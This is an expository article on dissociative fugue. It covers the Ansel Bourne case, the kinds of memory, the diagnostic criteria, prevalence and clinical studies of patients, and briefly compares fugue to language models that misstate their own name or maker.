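# Dissociative Fugue: Losing One's Name and History While Keeping One's Character

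## What dissociative fugue is

Dissociative fugue is a rare psychiatric condition in which a person leaves home or work without warning and cannot recall some or all of their past, often including their own name. Some people in a fugue wander in confusion. Others travel with apparent purpose, take a new name, find work, and seem ordinary to the people they meet. A fugue can last from hours to months. When it ends, patients typically report finding themselves in a strange place with no memory of how they got there. The name comes from the Latin *fugere*, to flee.

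Psychiatrists regard fugue as a form of dissociative amnesia, which is a loss of autobiographical memory without enough brain damage to explain it. They presume the cause is psychological. In *Dissociative Amnesia*, Spiegel (2025) lists the usual suspected causes as combat, abuse, disaster, bereavement, money trouble and severe inner conflict. Whether the diagnosis identifies a real disorder of memory is disputed.

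### The case of Ansel Bourne

The American psychologist and philosopher William James gave one of the earliest detailed descriptions of dissociative fugue in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He knew the patient personally and published the man's name with his permission.

Ansel Bourne, of Greene, Rhode Island, trained as a carpenter and became an itinerant preacher after a sudden conversion from atheism shortly before he turned thirty. He suffered from headaches, spells of low spirits, and a few fits of unconsciousness lasting up to an hour. On January 17, 1887, he withdrew 551 dollars from a bank in Providence to pay for a plot of land, settled some bills, and boarded a Pawtucket horse-car. When he did not come home, newspapers published notices of his disappearance, and the police, suspecting foul play, searched for him without success.

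About two weeks later a man calling himself A. J. Brown rented a small shop in Norristown, Pennsylvania. He stocked it with stationery, confectionery and fruit, cooked and slept in the back room, made several trips to Philadelphia, and went regularly to church. Nobody in Norristown found him odd. On the morning of March 14 he woke in a fright and called in the people of the house to ask where he was. He told them his name was Ansel Bourne. He knew nothing of Norristown or of shopkeeping, and the last thing he remembered was drawing the money in Providence, which seemed to him like yesterday. The household sent for a doctor, Louis Read, who at first thought him insane. Telegrams from Providence then confirmed the story, and a nephew came to take him home. Bourne had apparently lost more than twenty pounds, and he was so horrified by the thought of the shop that he would not enter it again.

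The two months stayed blank until June 1890, when James persuaded Bourne to undergo hypnosis. In the trance he readily recalled his time as Brown but lost his memories as Bourne. He had heard of Ansel Bourne but did not know that he had ever met him, and he did not recognise Mrs. Bourne. He described the missing fortnight (an afternoon in Boston, a night in New York, an afternoon in Newark, ten days or more in Philadelphia) and gave many details of the shop. The only motives he offered were trouble at home and a wish for rest. He could not say how he came to be in the horse-car or how he had left the shop. James tried to join the two sets of memories by suggestion, but failed.

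The evidence for this story is weaker than it seems. No doctor saw Brown before the morning he vanished, so the account of his conduct comes from neighbours, and the account of his state of mind comes from trance sessions held three years later. By then Bourne had long known that he had kept a shop under another name, and he could have invented some of the detail from that knowledge. The fortnight before Norristown would have been a better test, since nobody had told him about it. But the hotel registers no longer existed, the boarding house he named had been demolished, and James could confirm none of it. James also conceded that every detail of the case was consistent with faking. His only evidence against faking was the opinion of the doctors and acquaintances who knew Bourne, nearly all of whom thought him honest.

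### Knowledge of oneself, character and being the same person

For six weeks the shopkeeper in Norristown gave the wrong answer when asked who he was. If he was sincere, he had suffered identity loss, which here means being unable to say or recognise who one is. This is a failure of knowledge, and like other such failures it does not change the facts. A man who has forgotten that he is Ansel Bourne may still be Ansel Bourne, just as he would still have a date of birth if he forgot it.

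Brown's character, however, seems much like Bourne's, where character means a person's lasting temperament, manners, values and taste, as shown in conduct. Bourne, the preacher, was known for his uprightness. Brown, the shopkeeper, was orderly, quiet and devout, and once gave an address at a prayer meeting that his listeners thought was good. James called him "a rather shrunken, dejected, and amnesic extract of Mr. Bourne himself". The match was imperfect, since Bourne had never had anything to do with trade. Character may also change when memory is lost. In the same chapter, James describes Louis V., a French youth whose legs were paralysed for three years after a viper bit him and he had convulsions. During the paralysis he was gentle and industrious. When it lifted, he lost all memory of those years, became quarrelsome and began to steal.

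Another question is whether Brown, the man behind the shop counter in February, was the same person as Bourne, who had stood in the bank in January. The nephew who fetched him evidently thought so. After failing to merge the two sets of memories, James wrote that Bourne's skull still covered "two distinct personal selves". He may have meant only that one man had two separate streams of recollection. If he meant it literally, the nephew would have disagreed. The two could have agreed on every fact about the shop, the trance and the horse-car without settling the matter, because what makes someone the same person over time is a philosophical question.

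### The kinds of memory

The phrase "lost their memory" is too imprecise for these cases. Psychologists divide long-term memory by what it holds and how it is expressed. The distinction between remembering events and knowing facts goes back largely to the Canadian psychologist Endel Tulving, who proposed it in 1972. Four kinds of memory matter for fugue.

| Kind | What it holds | In the Bourne case |
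|---|---|---|
| Episodic memory | Particular events one lived through | In trance, as Brown, he could recall nothing of his life before the horse-car; awake, as Bourne, nothing of the two months |
| Personal semantic memory | Facts about oneself, such as name, address and occupation | He gave his name as Brown, and in trance did not know that he was married to Mrs. Bourne |
| General semantic memory | Facts about the world | He knew what a small shop sells and how to get to Philadelphia |
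| Procedural memory | Learned skill that shows in performance and need not be put into words | He could still cook for himself |

People can have personal semantic memory of something without episodic memory of it. They know where they were born without remembering the event, and they learned most of what they know about their early childhood from their parents. A person could therefore lose many episodic memories and still know their name. This is the common pattern after brain damage. In 1953, a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards, Molaison could form almost no new memories of events, but he knew who he was. He also improved with practice at tracing a star seen in a mirror, though he did not remember the earlier sessions, which is good evidence that skill learning depends on other parts of the brain.

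These categories can be hard to apply to real patients. At the prayer meeting, Brown described an incident he had witnessed as Bourne. James gives this a single line and does not record whether Brown told it as his own experience, so the case can be read in two ways. If Brown told it as his own experience, he had kept a memory of an episode from his lost life but not the name that went with it. If he told it as a story he happened to know, he had kept the content as general knowledge but lost the sense of having been there.

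Amnesia can also be classified as retrograde, the loss of memories from before the illness or injury began, or anterograde, difficulty forming new memories afterwards. Molaison's amnesia was mainly anterograde, whereas amnesia in fugue is mainly retrograde. A man who keeps a shop in stock for six weeks, and finds his way back to it from Philadelphia, is learning and retaining new things. Neurologists use the term focal retrograde amnesia when a patient has lost memories of a past period of months to decades but new learning is largely intact. The term describes the pattern without specifying its cause.

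Memory can fail at three stages: encoding, when the brain forms a record of an event; storage, when it keeps that record; and retrieval, when it brings the record to mind. Someone who was very drunk last night may never have encoded the evening, in which case no cue will bring it back. A name on the tip of the tongue is in storage, but retrieval has failed for the moment. If Bourne's trance memories of Norristown were genuine, his brain had encoded and stored those weeks, but he could not retrieve them in waking life. Some clinical references treat the condition as a retrieval failure by definition. PsychDB's *Dissociative Amnesia*, an online psychiatry reference, describes the loss as always potentially reversible because the memory remains in storage. That claim goes beyond what anyone can observe. A memory that returns was in storage, provided that it is a true memory and the patient did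 not relearn the facts from other people. But recovery in some patients does not prove that others still have the memories they never recover.

### The current definitions

Two manuals set the criteria for diagnosing dissociative fugue: the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, currently in the text revision of its fifth edition (DSM-5-TR), and the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases*, currently in its eleventh revision (ICD-11). Both classify fugue under dissociative amnesia, but they differ on what counts as a fugue.

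By Spiegel's account, the DSM-5-TR criteria for dissociative amnesia are as follows:

- The patient cannot recall important personal information, usually connected with trauma or stress, in a way that goes beyond normal forgetting.
- The symptoms cause significant distress, or significantly impair the patient's social or working life.
- No drug and no other disorder accounts for them better. The disorders to exclude are dementia, certain epileptic seizures, substance use, brain injury, post-traumatic stress disorder and the other dissociative disorders.

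Much of the diagnosis therefore involves ruling out other causes. Spiegel recommends a brain scan, an electroencephalogram to look for seizures, and blood and urine tests for drugs. Bourne had none of these tests. His fits of unconsciousness would worry a neurologist today, and James left open whether the case had "an epileptic element".

In DSM-5-TR, dissociative fugue is dissociative amnesia with purposeful travel or bewildered wandering. Until 2013 it was a separate diagnosis in the DSM, which required sudden travel with an inability to recall one's past, plus either confusion about one's identity or the adoption of a new one. Spiegel, Loewenstein and colleagues (2011) recommended merging it into dissociative amnesia in *Dissociative Disorders in DSM-5*. In a later article with the same title, Spiegel, Lewis-Fernandez and colleagues (2013) explained that the diagnoses were merged because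 fugue is rare and always involves amnesia, but does not always involve confused wandering or loss of personal identity.

ICD-11 also made fugue a subtype of dissociative amnesia, but it kept the older requirement that the patient lose their sense of identity. ICD-10 had given fugue its own code, F44.1, which the German government's health portal still uses to explain the condition to patients in *ICD-Code F44.1*. The ICD-11 text, reproduced by the coding service Find-A-Code, divides *6B61 Dissociative amnesia* into cases with and without fugue. The general criteria for dissociative amnesia resemble the American ones. For the fugue subtype, *6B61.0 Dissociative amnesia with dissociative fugue* adds that the patient no longer has a sense of who they are, and has suddenly left their home, their job or the people close to them for days or weeks. The patient may also take on a new identity, but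 this isn't required. According to WHO's *Clinical descriptions and diagnostic requirements for ICD-11 mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental disorders* (2024), countries began reporting health statistics under ICD-11 on January 1, 2022.

A woman who disappears for a week and cannot recall the past year, but knows her name throughout, could be diagnosed with fugue under DSM-5-TR. Under ICD-11, she would be diagnosed with dissociative amnesia without fugue. A man who wakes in his own bed unable to say who he is does not have fugue under either manual, because he has not gone anywhere. His case is still more informative than hers for questions about identity. Travel and identity loss often occur together, but a study that recruits patients by the label "fugue" may include people with only one of the two.

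Clinicians also sort dissociative amnesia by how much is missing. In localized amnesia, the patient cannot recall the events of a particular period, such as several days of combat. This is the most common form, according to PsychDB. In selective amnesia, the patient recalls only some events of the period, or only part of a traumatic event. In generalized amnesia, the patient forgets their whole life history and may also forget their identity. Generalized amnesia is rare and usually begins suddenly. According to Spiegel, it is more common among combat veterans, victims of sexual assault and others under extreme stress. Bourne seems to have had generalized amnesia while he was Brown and then, from the morning of March 14, localized amnesia for the previous two months.

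The word "generalized" refers to the extent of the autobiographical loss, and does not mean that the patient has forgotten how to speak or what a shop is. But Spiegel notes that some patients can no longer use well-learned skills and have lost knowledge about the world, and Johns Hopkins Guides' *Dissociative Amnesia* also allows for the loss of semantic and procedural knowledge. The popular picture of a person who has lost a name and nothing else therefore fits only some patients.

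### How common it is

Textbooks often put the prevalence of dissociative fugue at 0.2%, or two people in a thousand, but solid evidence for this figure is hard to find. Lumen Learning, a publisher of online course material, gives it for the United States and credits the American Psychiatric Association's 2000 manual, the edition then current, but cites no survey.

A survey in Turkey produced the same figure. In *Prevalence of dissociative disorders among women in the general population*, Sar, Akyuz and Dogan (2007) interviewed 628 women in 500 homes in a city in central Turkey, using a structured interview designed to detect dissociative disorders. Sar's later review, *Epidemiology of Dissociative Disorders* (2011), identifies the city as Sivas and reports that exactly one of the women had fugue as a condition on its own, which rounds to 0.2%. The manual could not have taken its figure from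 the published article, which appeared seven years after the manual. Sar and colleagues collected their data in 1997, so the manual could conceivably have used them before publication, but coincidence is more likely. One case is the smallest nonzero count a survey can find, and in a sample of about this size it always rounds to 0.2%.

The 0.2% estimate is imprecise because it is based on one case among 628 women. By the standard calculation, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.004% to 0.9%. The sample included no men. The estimate also excludes women whose fugue was part of a more complex dissociative disorder, although Sar remarks that fugue usually occurred as part of such a disorder.

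Estimates for dissociative amnesia as a whole are hardly more certain. Spiegel gives a range of 0.2% to 7.3%, whose lower end is easily confused with the fugue figure. The upper end matches the share of women in the second Sivas survey who reported dissociative amnesia at some point in their lives. How investigators look for these disorders greatly affects how many they find. In an earlier survey in the same city, which Sar also reviews, investigators gave 994 men and women a questionnaire and selected those with high scores for interviews, but lost about three quarters of those selected before the interviews took place. That survey put the rate of all dissociative disorders at 1.7%, compared with 18.3% in the second survey, which used a structured interview. Large national surveys of mental health don't resolve the uncertainty, because their standard interviews have had no section on dissociation.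 Clinicians who write about fugue consistently consider it rare, but no survey has measured how rare it is.

### How a language model is made

Some language models keep the same manner across conversations but give false answers about their own name or maker, a pattern that can be compared to fugue. A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights.

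Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, they run the program on an enormous body of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions to make the next ones slightly better. The resulting model can continue text in almost any voice and has no settled name. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant with a name, a manner and rules of conduct. In this stage, developers use sample dialogues and scores for the model's replies to adjust the same weights further. The weights normally stay fixed once the model is in use.

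Besides its weights, a model can draw only on its context, the text it is processing at that moment, including the conversation so far. An operator can place a system prompt before the conversation, and this may state the model's name and maker. Nothing carries over to a new conversation unless the surrounding software saves it and inserts it again. The right answer to a question about the model's maker can therefore come from the weights or the system prompt. If neither supplies it, the model will usually still give a plausible answer, and its training text may well contain the names of many other assistants.

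## What examination of patients finds

Nobody gave Ansel Bourne a memory test, and many later published accounts of dissociative amnesia describe a single patient. The largest recent series comes from St Thomas' Hospital in London, where police often bring people they have found in parks or railway stations unable to say who they are. Harrison, Johnston and colleagues (2017), in *Psychogenic amnesia* (another name for dissociative amnesia), reviewed the records and test results of 53 patients with the condition, three quarters of them men. They compared these patients with 21 neurological patients, whose memory disorders had a known physical cause, and 14 healthy people.

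The researchers sorted the patients by how the amnesia began and how long it lasted. Three of the groups had lost large parts of their past:

| Group | How it began | Past memory during the amnesia | After three to six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugue | A crisis, then wandering with identity loss; over within four weeks | Severe loss of facts and events from every period of life | Normal for facts, near normal for events |
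| Fugue leading to focal retrograde amnesia | As in fugue, but the patient relearned who they were and stayed amnesic for longer than four weeks | Worst for early life, milder for recent years | Some improvement; recent years still better |
| Focal retrograde amnesia without a fugue | Often a minor head injury or other slight neurological event | Worst for early life, milder for recent years | Some improvement; recent years still better |

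The fourth group had only gaps in memory, usually connected with stressful events. According to Woolie's *Psychogenic amnesia*, a critical discussion of the study on a patients' forum, this group contained five patients, which leaves 48 in the three groups above.

### Scoring memory of one's own life

The team used the Autobiographical Memory Interview, which covers three periods: childhood up to 18, early adulthood up to the mid-thirties, and recent life. In one part, the person recalls facts about their own past, such as the name of a school. *A Longitudinal Study of Episodic and Semantic Autobiographical Memory in aMCI*, which used the same interview, lists a maximum factual score of 21 points per period, or 63 in all.

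In the other part, patients try to recall three events from each period. A memory with a specific time and place scores three points, a less specific memory two, and a vague memory one. No answer, or only a general fact, scores zero. The maximum for this part is therefore nine points per period, or 27 in all. Saying that the family used to go to the seaside would score low, while describing the afternoon in Brighton when a brother fell off the pier, in the summer before secondary school, would get full marks.

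The interview scores memory for events and facts separately, so it can distinguish a patient who has forgotten events but remembers facts from one who has forgotten both. It can't show why an answer is missing, because a patient who cannot remember, one who avoids trying and one who is lying can all score zero.

### Which parts of the past are missing

During the fugue, patients did very badly on both facts and events from every period of life. Damage to the hippocampus can have a different effect. *Characterizing memory loss in patients with autoimmune limbic encephalitis hippocampal lesions* describes seven patients in whom brain inflammation had damaged the hippocampus. They recalled events poorly but could still answer questions about personal facts, much as Henry Molaison still knew who he was.

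The age of the lost memories also differs. Patients with organic amnesia, which results from brain damage or disease, typically remember their early life better than recent years. The French psychologist Théodore Ribot described this pattern in the nineteenth century. Harrison and colleagues found the reverse in both groups with focal retrograde amnesia, who did worst on childhood and early adulthood and somewhat better on recent life.

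The contrast is less reliable than it looks, because many organic cases don't follow Ribot's rule. In *Human retrograde amnesia and memory consolidation*, an analysis of published studies of organic amnesia, about 55% of the data on autobiographical memory did not fit the standard account. The seven patients with inflammation showed no gradient.

That analysis also points out that with questions about recent life, it is often unclear whether the events happened before or after the amnesia began. This problem could be worse in focal retrograde amnesia, because these patients can still learn. A patient interviewed six months after losing their memory might answer some questions using memories formed during those six months, or what a spouse has told them since. The reversed gradient could then partly reflect new learning.

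Individual patients can also depart from the group pattern. *Prefrontally mediated inhibition of memory systems in dissociative amnesia* describes a 27-year-old man who woke one morning not knowing who or where he was. He learned his name and profession from an identity card in his wallet. He had been working for about four years, had recently been very busy, and was worried about his approaching marriage. After about two days he recovered most of his memories, but not those of the previous four and a half years. This loss of recent rather than early memories is the opposite of the reversed gradient.

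### Who loses their identity

Only the psychogenic patients lost their identity. *Conspirators in their own memory loss* (Jarrett, 2017) reports that this was most common in those who had begun with a fugue, although some patients with focal retrograde amnesia and no fugue also lost their identity for a time. One fugue patient compared it to being put into an adult body without knowing its past. Failure to recognise family was most common in the two focal groups, but it also happened occasionally in neurological patients.

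This is the study's most important finding for questions about identity, but it rests on only 21 neurological patients. If one neurological patient in eight lost their identity, about 6% of samples that size would include no such patient. The finding is also partly circular, because doctors regard not knowing one's own name as a sign of psychogenic amnesia, so they are more likely to place a patient who doesn't know their name in the psychogenic group.

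### New learning, and how much patients differ

While they were amnesic, the St Thomas' patients had mild difficulty learning new material, particularly recalling lists of words, but this was slight compared with the loss of their past. In Oxford University Press' *What causes psychogenic amnesia?*, a summary for general readers, the team compares the patients' performance during the amnesia with their scores three to six months later.

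Kritchevsky, Chang and Squire gave ten patients three tests of new learning and four tests of memory for the past (*Functional Amnesia*, 2004). As a group the patients learned normally, though some did poorly on verbal tests. All of them had trouble producing well-formed memories of specific events in their lives.

Results on other tests of old knowledge were mixed. The patients were as good as healthy people at telling the names of real cities from invented ones. Their scores on famous faces and past public events varied from patient to patient, but each patient's own pattern of good and bad scores was consistent.

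Kritchevsky and colleagues proposed that patients do worse on a test the more it seems to them like a test of memory. Recounting a childhood birthday obviously requires memory. Judging whether a city exists may feel more like a vocabulary question, even though the answer also depends on something learned long ago. Patients with different ideas of what memory is would therefore fail different tests.

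If this is right, patients' beliefs help determine what they lose, which is hard to explain by damage to a particular memory system. The patients were not necessarily pretending, since a belief could affect recall without any intention to deceive. But someone who was feigning would also have to decide which questions an amnesiac should fail, and one of the ten patients later admitted to faking.

### How many recover

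Many of the fugues at St Thomas' ended within hours or days, often with little or no treatment. Like Bourne, the patients usually remained unable to remember the fugue period. When the team retested the fugue patients after three to six months, they scored normally for facts and nearly normally for events. Relatives can tell a patient the name of a school, but they could hardly supply a lifetime of detailed events in a few months, so the recovery suggests that much of the memory had remained in storage. Other researchers have tested this view with brain imaging.

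The fugue group did well partly because of how the researchers defined it. They counted patients whose memory returned within four weeks as fugue cases and put those who started the same way but stayed amnesic in a different group. A doctor cannot know on the first day which group a patient will belong to, so the fugue group's results are too optimistic as a forecast.

Recovery rates also depend on where researchers find their patients. Coons and Milstein (1992), in *Psychogenic Amnesia*, summarise a 1935 series by Abeles and Schilder in which 75% of 63 patients recovered spontaneously. About three quarters of the episodes lasted five days or less, though 15 patients had more than one episode.

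Coons and Milstein's 25 patients, at a specialist hospital in Indiana, had long-standing amnesia that did not resolve on its own. Most were missing stretches of their more distant past, and only one had a history of fugue. Coons and Milstein suspected that patients who recovered quickly never reached a hospital like theirs. Kritchevsky and colleagues studied ten patients, eight of whom still had retrograde amnesia at last contact, a median of 14 months after it began.

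### A recent case from Dubai

Hospitals can't always test patients as fully as researchers would. *Dissociative amnesia with fugue following a suicide attempt* (Alfahal, Hassan and Alowais, 2026) describes a man of about 50 who came to a Dubai hospital in April 2025 carrying a note that mentioned financial trouble. He could not give his name, age, nationality or address, or name any relatives. But he spoke fluent English and Farsi, knew what day it was and where he was, and could discuss geography and current affairs.

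A CT scan showed only long-standing changes in small blood vessels, a drug screen was negative, and neurologists found no physical explanation for the amnesia. But the hospital did not do an MRI scan or an electroencephalogram, which could have revealed subtler damage or seizures. It also did not give the patient any standardised test of memory or other mental abilities, so the claim that his general knowledge and reasoning were intact rests on what staff saw and heard over three weeks.

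The diagnosis of fugue is also open to question, since the fugue is less well documented than the patient's amnesia for his identity. The report says he had travelled far from any known home, but nobody knew where he lived. It also says he could not recall the journey, yet he told staff about going to a shopping area and then to the waterfront, and about what was in his bag.

During the second week the patient began to recall which football club he supported and what music he liked, and later perhaps parts of his name. Staff also noticed his sense of humour, but nobody who had known him before was available to say whether it was typical of him. The hospital contacted an embassy to try to identify him, and discharged him after about three weeks with his identity still unknown. It then lost touch with him, so it is not known whether he recovered.

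The team thought the patient was unlikely to be feigning because he was distressed, his story was consistent, and they could find no legal or financial motive. But they did not know who he was, so they had little way to check for a motive. Similar doubts arise elsewhere in the literature. Mangiulli's *A Critical Review of Dissociative Amnesia* examines 128 published cases to see how well they fit the diagnosis.

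### What comes before the amnesia

Money trouble like that of the man in Dubai often precedes a fugue. At St Thomas', depression, family or relationship problems, and trouble with money or work were more common in the psychogenic patients than in the neurological ones. Coons and Milstein's review of older studies lists marital and financial problems in several civilian series, disciplinary trouble among Royal Air Force patients, and legal trouble at an army hospital. All of these problems could cause severe stress, but they could also give someone a reason to feign memory loss.

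Stress may also be easier to find in these patients because doctors search harder for it. A participant in the forum discussion that Woolie started argued that doctors look for psychological causes mainly after ruling out physical ones. The records of psychogenic patients would then mention more problems even if the true rates were equal. This is a serious objection to a study based partly on case records. When no stress comes to light, the amnesia itself may be hiding the cause, as Staniloiu and Markowitsch (2012) note in *Towards Solving the Riddle of Forgetting in Functional Amnesia*. That is plausible, but it makes the link with stress hard to disprove.

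A history of head injury was unexpectedly common among the psychogenic patients at St Thomas'. Just over 40% had one, compared with 10% of the neurological patients. Harrison and colleagues suggest that an earlier injury may act as a "learning episode", so that someone who has once had a brief physical amnesia may be more likely to develop a psychological one under later stress. Their data can't establish this. Most of the psychogenic patients were men, who have more head injuries than women. The count also includes injuries that came just before the amnesia, which could not have been earlier learning episodes.

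A mild blow to the head doesn't normally erase years of memories. According to *Mild Traumatic Brain Injury and Functional Amnesia* (Mavroudis, Petridis and colleagues, 2026), concussion usually causes brief confusion, difficulty learning new information, and loss of memories from around the time of the injury. Most people recover within weeks. When brain damage does cause severe retrograde amnesia, it ordinarily impairs new learning as well. If a patient loses decades of memories after a minor knock but learns normally, the amnesia therefore needs another explanation.

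Mavroudis and colleagues propose a "two-hit" hypothesis. The first hit is a concussion, which temporarily disturbs the brain networks that control attention, emotion and recall. The second is usually psychological, such as severe stress, fear of having lost one's abilities, or a lawsuit over the accident. Together they block access to memories that are still stored. People with earlier trauma, anxiety, depression or repeated concussions may be more vulnerable.

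The two-hit hypothesis and the learning explanation both connect head injury with stress, but they differ on which injuries should matter. If patients learn from an earlier amnesia, an injury many years ago could matter, but mainly if it caused memory loss. If concussion temporarily weakens control over recall, recent injuries should matter most, whether or not they caused amnesia. Comparing the timing and effects of patients' past injuries could help decide between the two. The two-hit hypothesis is still a proposal, from a review of existing research that did not test it on new patients.

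### How often patients take a new identity

Bourne's life as A. J. Brown is unusual even among fugues. According to the American Psychiatric Association's 2000 manual, most fugues do not involve a new identity, but the manual gave no percentage, and a reliable figure is hard to find. The typical patient at St Thomas' had lost their identity without taking on a new one. The man in Dubai also had no alternative name or history, and told staff that his mind felt blank.

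Hospital cases may underrepresent people who take on new identities, however. A person who cannot answer a police officer's questions is likely to be taken to a doctor, but someone with a new name, a job and a plausible story may attract no attention. Brown saw no doctor until he woke up as Bourne.

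## Whether skills, manners and temperament persist

Brown's neighbours said he ran his shop as soberly as Bourne had lived. Clinicians have often reported that other patients also kept their abilities and ways of behaving after losing their names and histories. Abilities and temperament need not persist together. A carpenter who lost his memory could still know his trade even if his temper had changed completely. Researchers have tested some patients' skills and general knowledge, but they have almost never measured temperament.

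### Skills

Most clinicians who have described these patients agree that the patients keep their learned skills. Schacter and Kihlstrom (1989) reported this consensus in a handbook chapter also titled *Functional Amnesia*, but knew of no systematic study behind it. They suspected that nobody had tested the claim because everyone took it for granted. In *Generalized dissociative amnesia*, van der Hart and Nijenhuis (2001) reviewed 32 published cases and found that formal tests of skills were still largely missing.

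The cases in their review range from no loss of skill to almost complete loss. After a heavy fall, Thomas Hanna, a young clergyman, behaved like an infant. He did not understand speech and had little control over his movements. But he learned very quickly, and picked up the banjo, which he had never played before, in only a few hours. The fall had knocked him unconscious, so a brain injury may have contributed.

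Other patients report narrower losses, and *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* (Staniloiu and Markowitsch, 2012) lists cooking, driving, tying shoes, typing, knitting, playing the piano and telling the time. The Italian neuropsychologist Ennio De Renzi and his colleagues were wary of such reports. Some patients refused to try the skill in front of anyone, so nobody saw them fail. Others may have forgotten facts that the skill depends on. A man who can't remember the steps of shaving will be clumsy with a razor at first, even if his motor skills are intact. One loss did seem real to De Renzi's team. The handwriting of a 58-year-old patient they called Andrea changed, and attempts to retrain it failed.

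Some patients keep a skill without knowing that they have it. Staniloiu and Markowitsch describe a man who had forgotten that he owned a valuable collection of antique clocks but handled their delicate mechanisms without hesitation. His amnesia probably had both physical and psychological causes. *Two Routes to Losing One's Past Life* (Ouellet, Rouleau and colleagues, 2009) reports the same pattern in AC, a woman who lost her past during a period of intense psychological suffering, and DD, a man with a nail-gun injury to his right temporal lobe. Both kept complex motor skills but had no awareness of having learned them. This pattern is therefore not limited to amnesia with a psychological cause.

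The few laboratory tests give mixed results. A patient known as FL, who mainly had trouble retaining new events, did very badly at tracing a shape seen in a mirror and at following a moving target, and did not improve on the second day. Another patient, BC, got better at reading mirror writing with practice. But these tasks measure how well someone learns new skills, while the claim about fugue is that old ones persist. A closer test is the case of a former soldier whom shellfire had buried alive. He could still accurately play the pieces he knew, although he no longer knew their titles.

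### General knowledge and the case of P.N.

The first detailed measurements come from P.N., a 21-year-old man who approached a policeman in Toronto complaining of severe back pain. At the hospital he found that he could not give his name, but he remembered a nickname, which *Functional Retrograde Amnesia* (Schacter, Wang and colleagues, 1982) replaces with "Lumberjack". A cousin saw his picture in a newspaper and told the staff that P.N.'s grandfather, the person P.N. was closest to, had died the week before. P.N. remembered neither the grandfather nor the funeral. His memory came back after four days, while he was watching a funeral scene in a television series.

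To test P.N.'s general knowledge, Schacter and colleagues showed him 24 photographs of people who had become famous between the 1920s and the 1970s. If he could not name someone, they gave him clues and then a choice of four names. He got 15 right during the amnesia and 16 three weeks later, after his memory had returned. A man of similar age with a brain injury got 20 and then 19. The amnesia was probably not the reason for P.N.'s lower scores, since he did hardly any better after he recovered.

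His memory for his own life changed much more. The researchers read him 24 common words and asked for a personal memory related to each. He produced 22 memories, but 86% came from the four days since the amnesia began. After he recovered, 92% of the memories he gave came from before the amnesia.

During P.N.'s amnesia, Schacter and colleagues also asked him for older memories only, and he found 17. Eleven were of a courier job he had held about a year earlier, where his workmates had called him Lumberjack. He took about 13 seconds to recall each of these, compared with 34 seconds for each of the other six. The researchers suggested that a name might help a person retrieve the memories associated with it. P.N. had forgotten his real name and most of his life, but he remembered the nickname and the job where it was used. Schacter and colleagues also noted that he remembered the job as one of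 the happiest times of his life, so the memories may have survived because they were pleasant. This case cannot separate the two explanations, because the nickname and the happiness came from the same period.

### Knowledge without recollection

P.N. knew that he was remembering the courier job. Psychologists call this explicit memory. In implicit memory, past experience affects what a person does without any attempt to remember, and often without the person noticing.

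In early case reports, some patients seemed to retain traces of memories they had lost. In 1909, a doctor named Jones asked a patient who did not recognise his wife or daughter to guess what names might suit them, and he guessed both correctly. Another patient, asked to dial a telephone number at random, repeatedly dialled her mother's. A third took the name James Williamson from a shop opposite the hospital, and his real name turned out to be William Jameson. Coincidence is hard to rule out, because both of the third patient's names are common and a doctor is more likely to write up a lucky guess than a wrong one.

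Controlled tests of implicit memory for a patient's own past have not worked so well. In one test, the patient sees the first few letters of a word and completes it with whatever comes to mind. Kopelman and colleagues used the opening letters of names and places from a patient's past, and found no sign of implicit memory. The German psychologist Hans Markowitsch and his team gave a similar test to NN, a man of 37 who had lost his identity in a fugue. They mixed 19 items from his past with 40 others. When he reached "TAR", he asked whether they had made the test specially for him, because his son's name was Tareck. He then searched the list for names he knew, which made the result useless as a measure of implicit memory. Other patients have performed normally on standard versions of the test, but these measure only whether recently seen words affect later answers, not whether anything from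 the patient's earlier life survives.

Glisky, Ryan and colleagues (2004), in *A case of psychogenic fugue*, investigated much more fully a patient, FF, who had lost his past, his identity and his native language, German. They compared him with speakers of both German and English, some of whom did the tasks normally while others pretended to have forgotten German. They also ran electrophysiological tests, which record electrical activity in the body, and scanned his brain while he judged whether strings of letters were real words.

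FF had no explicit knowledge of German, but tests suggested that he still knew implicitly how German words relate in meaning. He also seemed to have implicit knowledge of facts about his own life. He did poorly on tests of executive control, the ability to direct one's attention and thinking.

FF later told the researchers that after about ten days he had somehow been aware that he knew German. It belonged to a part of his life that he "just wanted to lock away", and he could not say whether he had kept it out deliberately. From then on, a test could have measured what he was willing to admit as well as what he could recall. The results are still good evidence that he had not lost his German, but weaker evidence that he was unaware of it.

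### Self-description in patient JH

Few researchers have asked patients with dissociative amnesia to describe themselves. *Self, memory, and imagining the future in a case of psychogenic amnesia* (Rathbone, Ellis and colleagues, 2015) reports one such study, of JH, a man of about 60. Police found him in July 2005 after his family reported him missing, and for six years he could recall almost nothing from before that month. He returned to full-time work within a few months and could drive, but said he had needed to relearn what some objects were, such as fire engines. In late 2011 he had three sessions of hypnotherapy and reported that his memories had suddenly returned. Rathbone and colleagues tested him before and after, and compared him with six healthy men.

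In the self-description task, JH completed the sentence "I am..." four times with things essential to who he was, then tried to recall up to eight events for each. In another task, he heard 20 words and tried to recall a specific past event for each. He also tried to imagine a specific future event for each of 20 different words.

| Measure | JH in 2011, amnesic | JH in 2012, recovered | Average of healthy men |
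|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about his own life (maximum 63) | 43 | 62 | Not tested |
| Events from his own life (maximum 27) | 13 | 25 | Not tested |
| Memories linked to "I am" statements (maximum 32) | 23 | 32 | Higher than JH in 2011 |
| Past events recalled from cue words (maximum 20) | 16 | 18 | 19.3 |
| Future events imagined from cue words (maximum 20) | 13 | 15 | 18.5 |

In 2011 JH called himself a husband, a "bampy" (grandfather), a DIY-er and a family person. All 23 memories he gave were from after July 2005, and he said all four descriptions had become true of him since then. Yet on another test he correctly dated his marriage to about thirty years earlier, so he apparently did not feel that being a husband had been part of him for as long as he had been married. In 2012 he again chose grandfather and family person, but replaced the other two with father and salesman. He now dated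 most of his descriptions to early adulthood, as the healthy men did.

This is good evidence that JH's view of himself had lost its connection to his past, but poor evidence about his character, because most of his statements named roles, such as grandfather and salesman, that a man of any temperament can hold. "Family person" comes closer to a value, and he chose it both times. But the study gives only one set of results for the healthy men, so it is unclear how many of their answers would have changed over a year.

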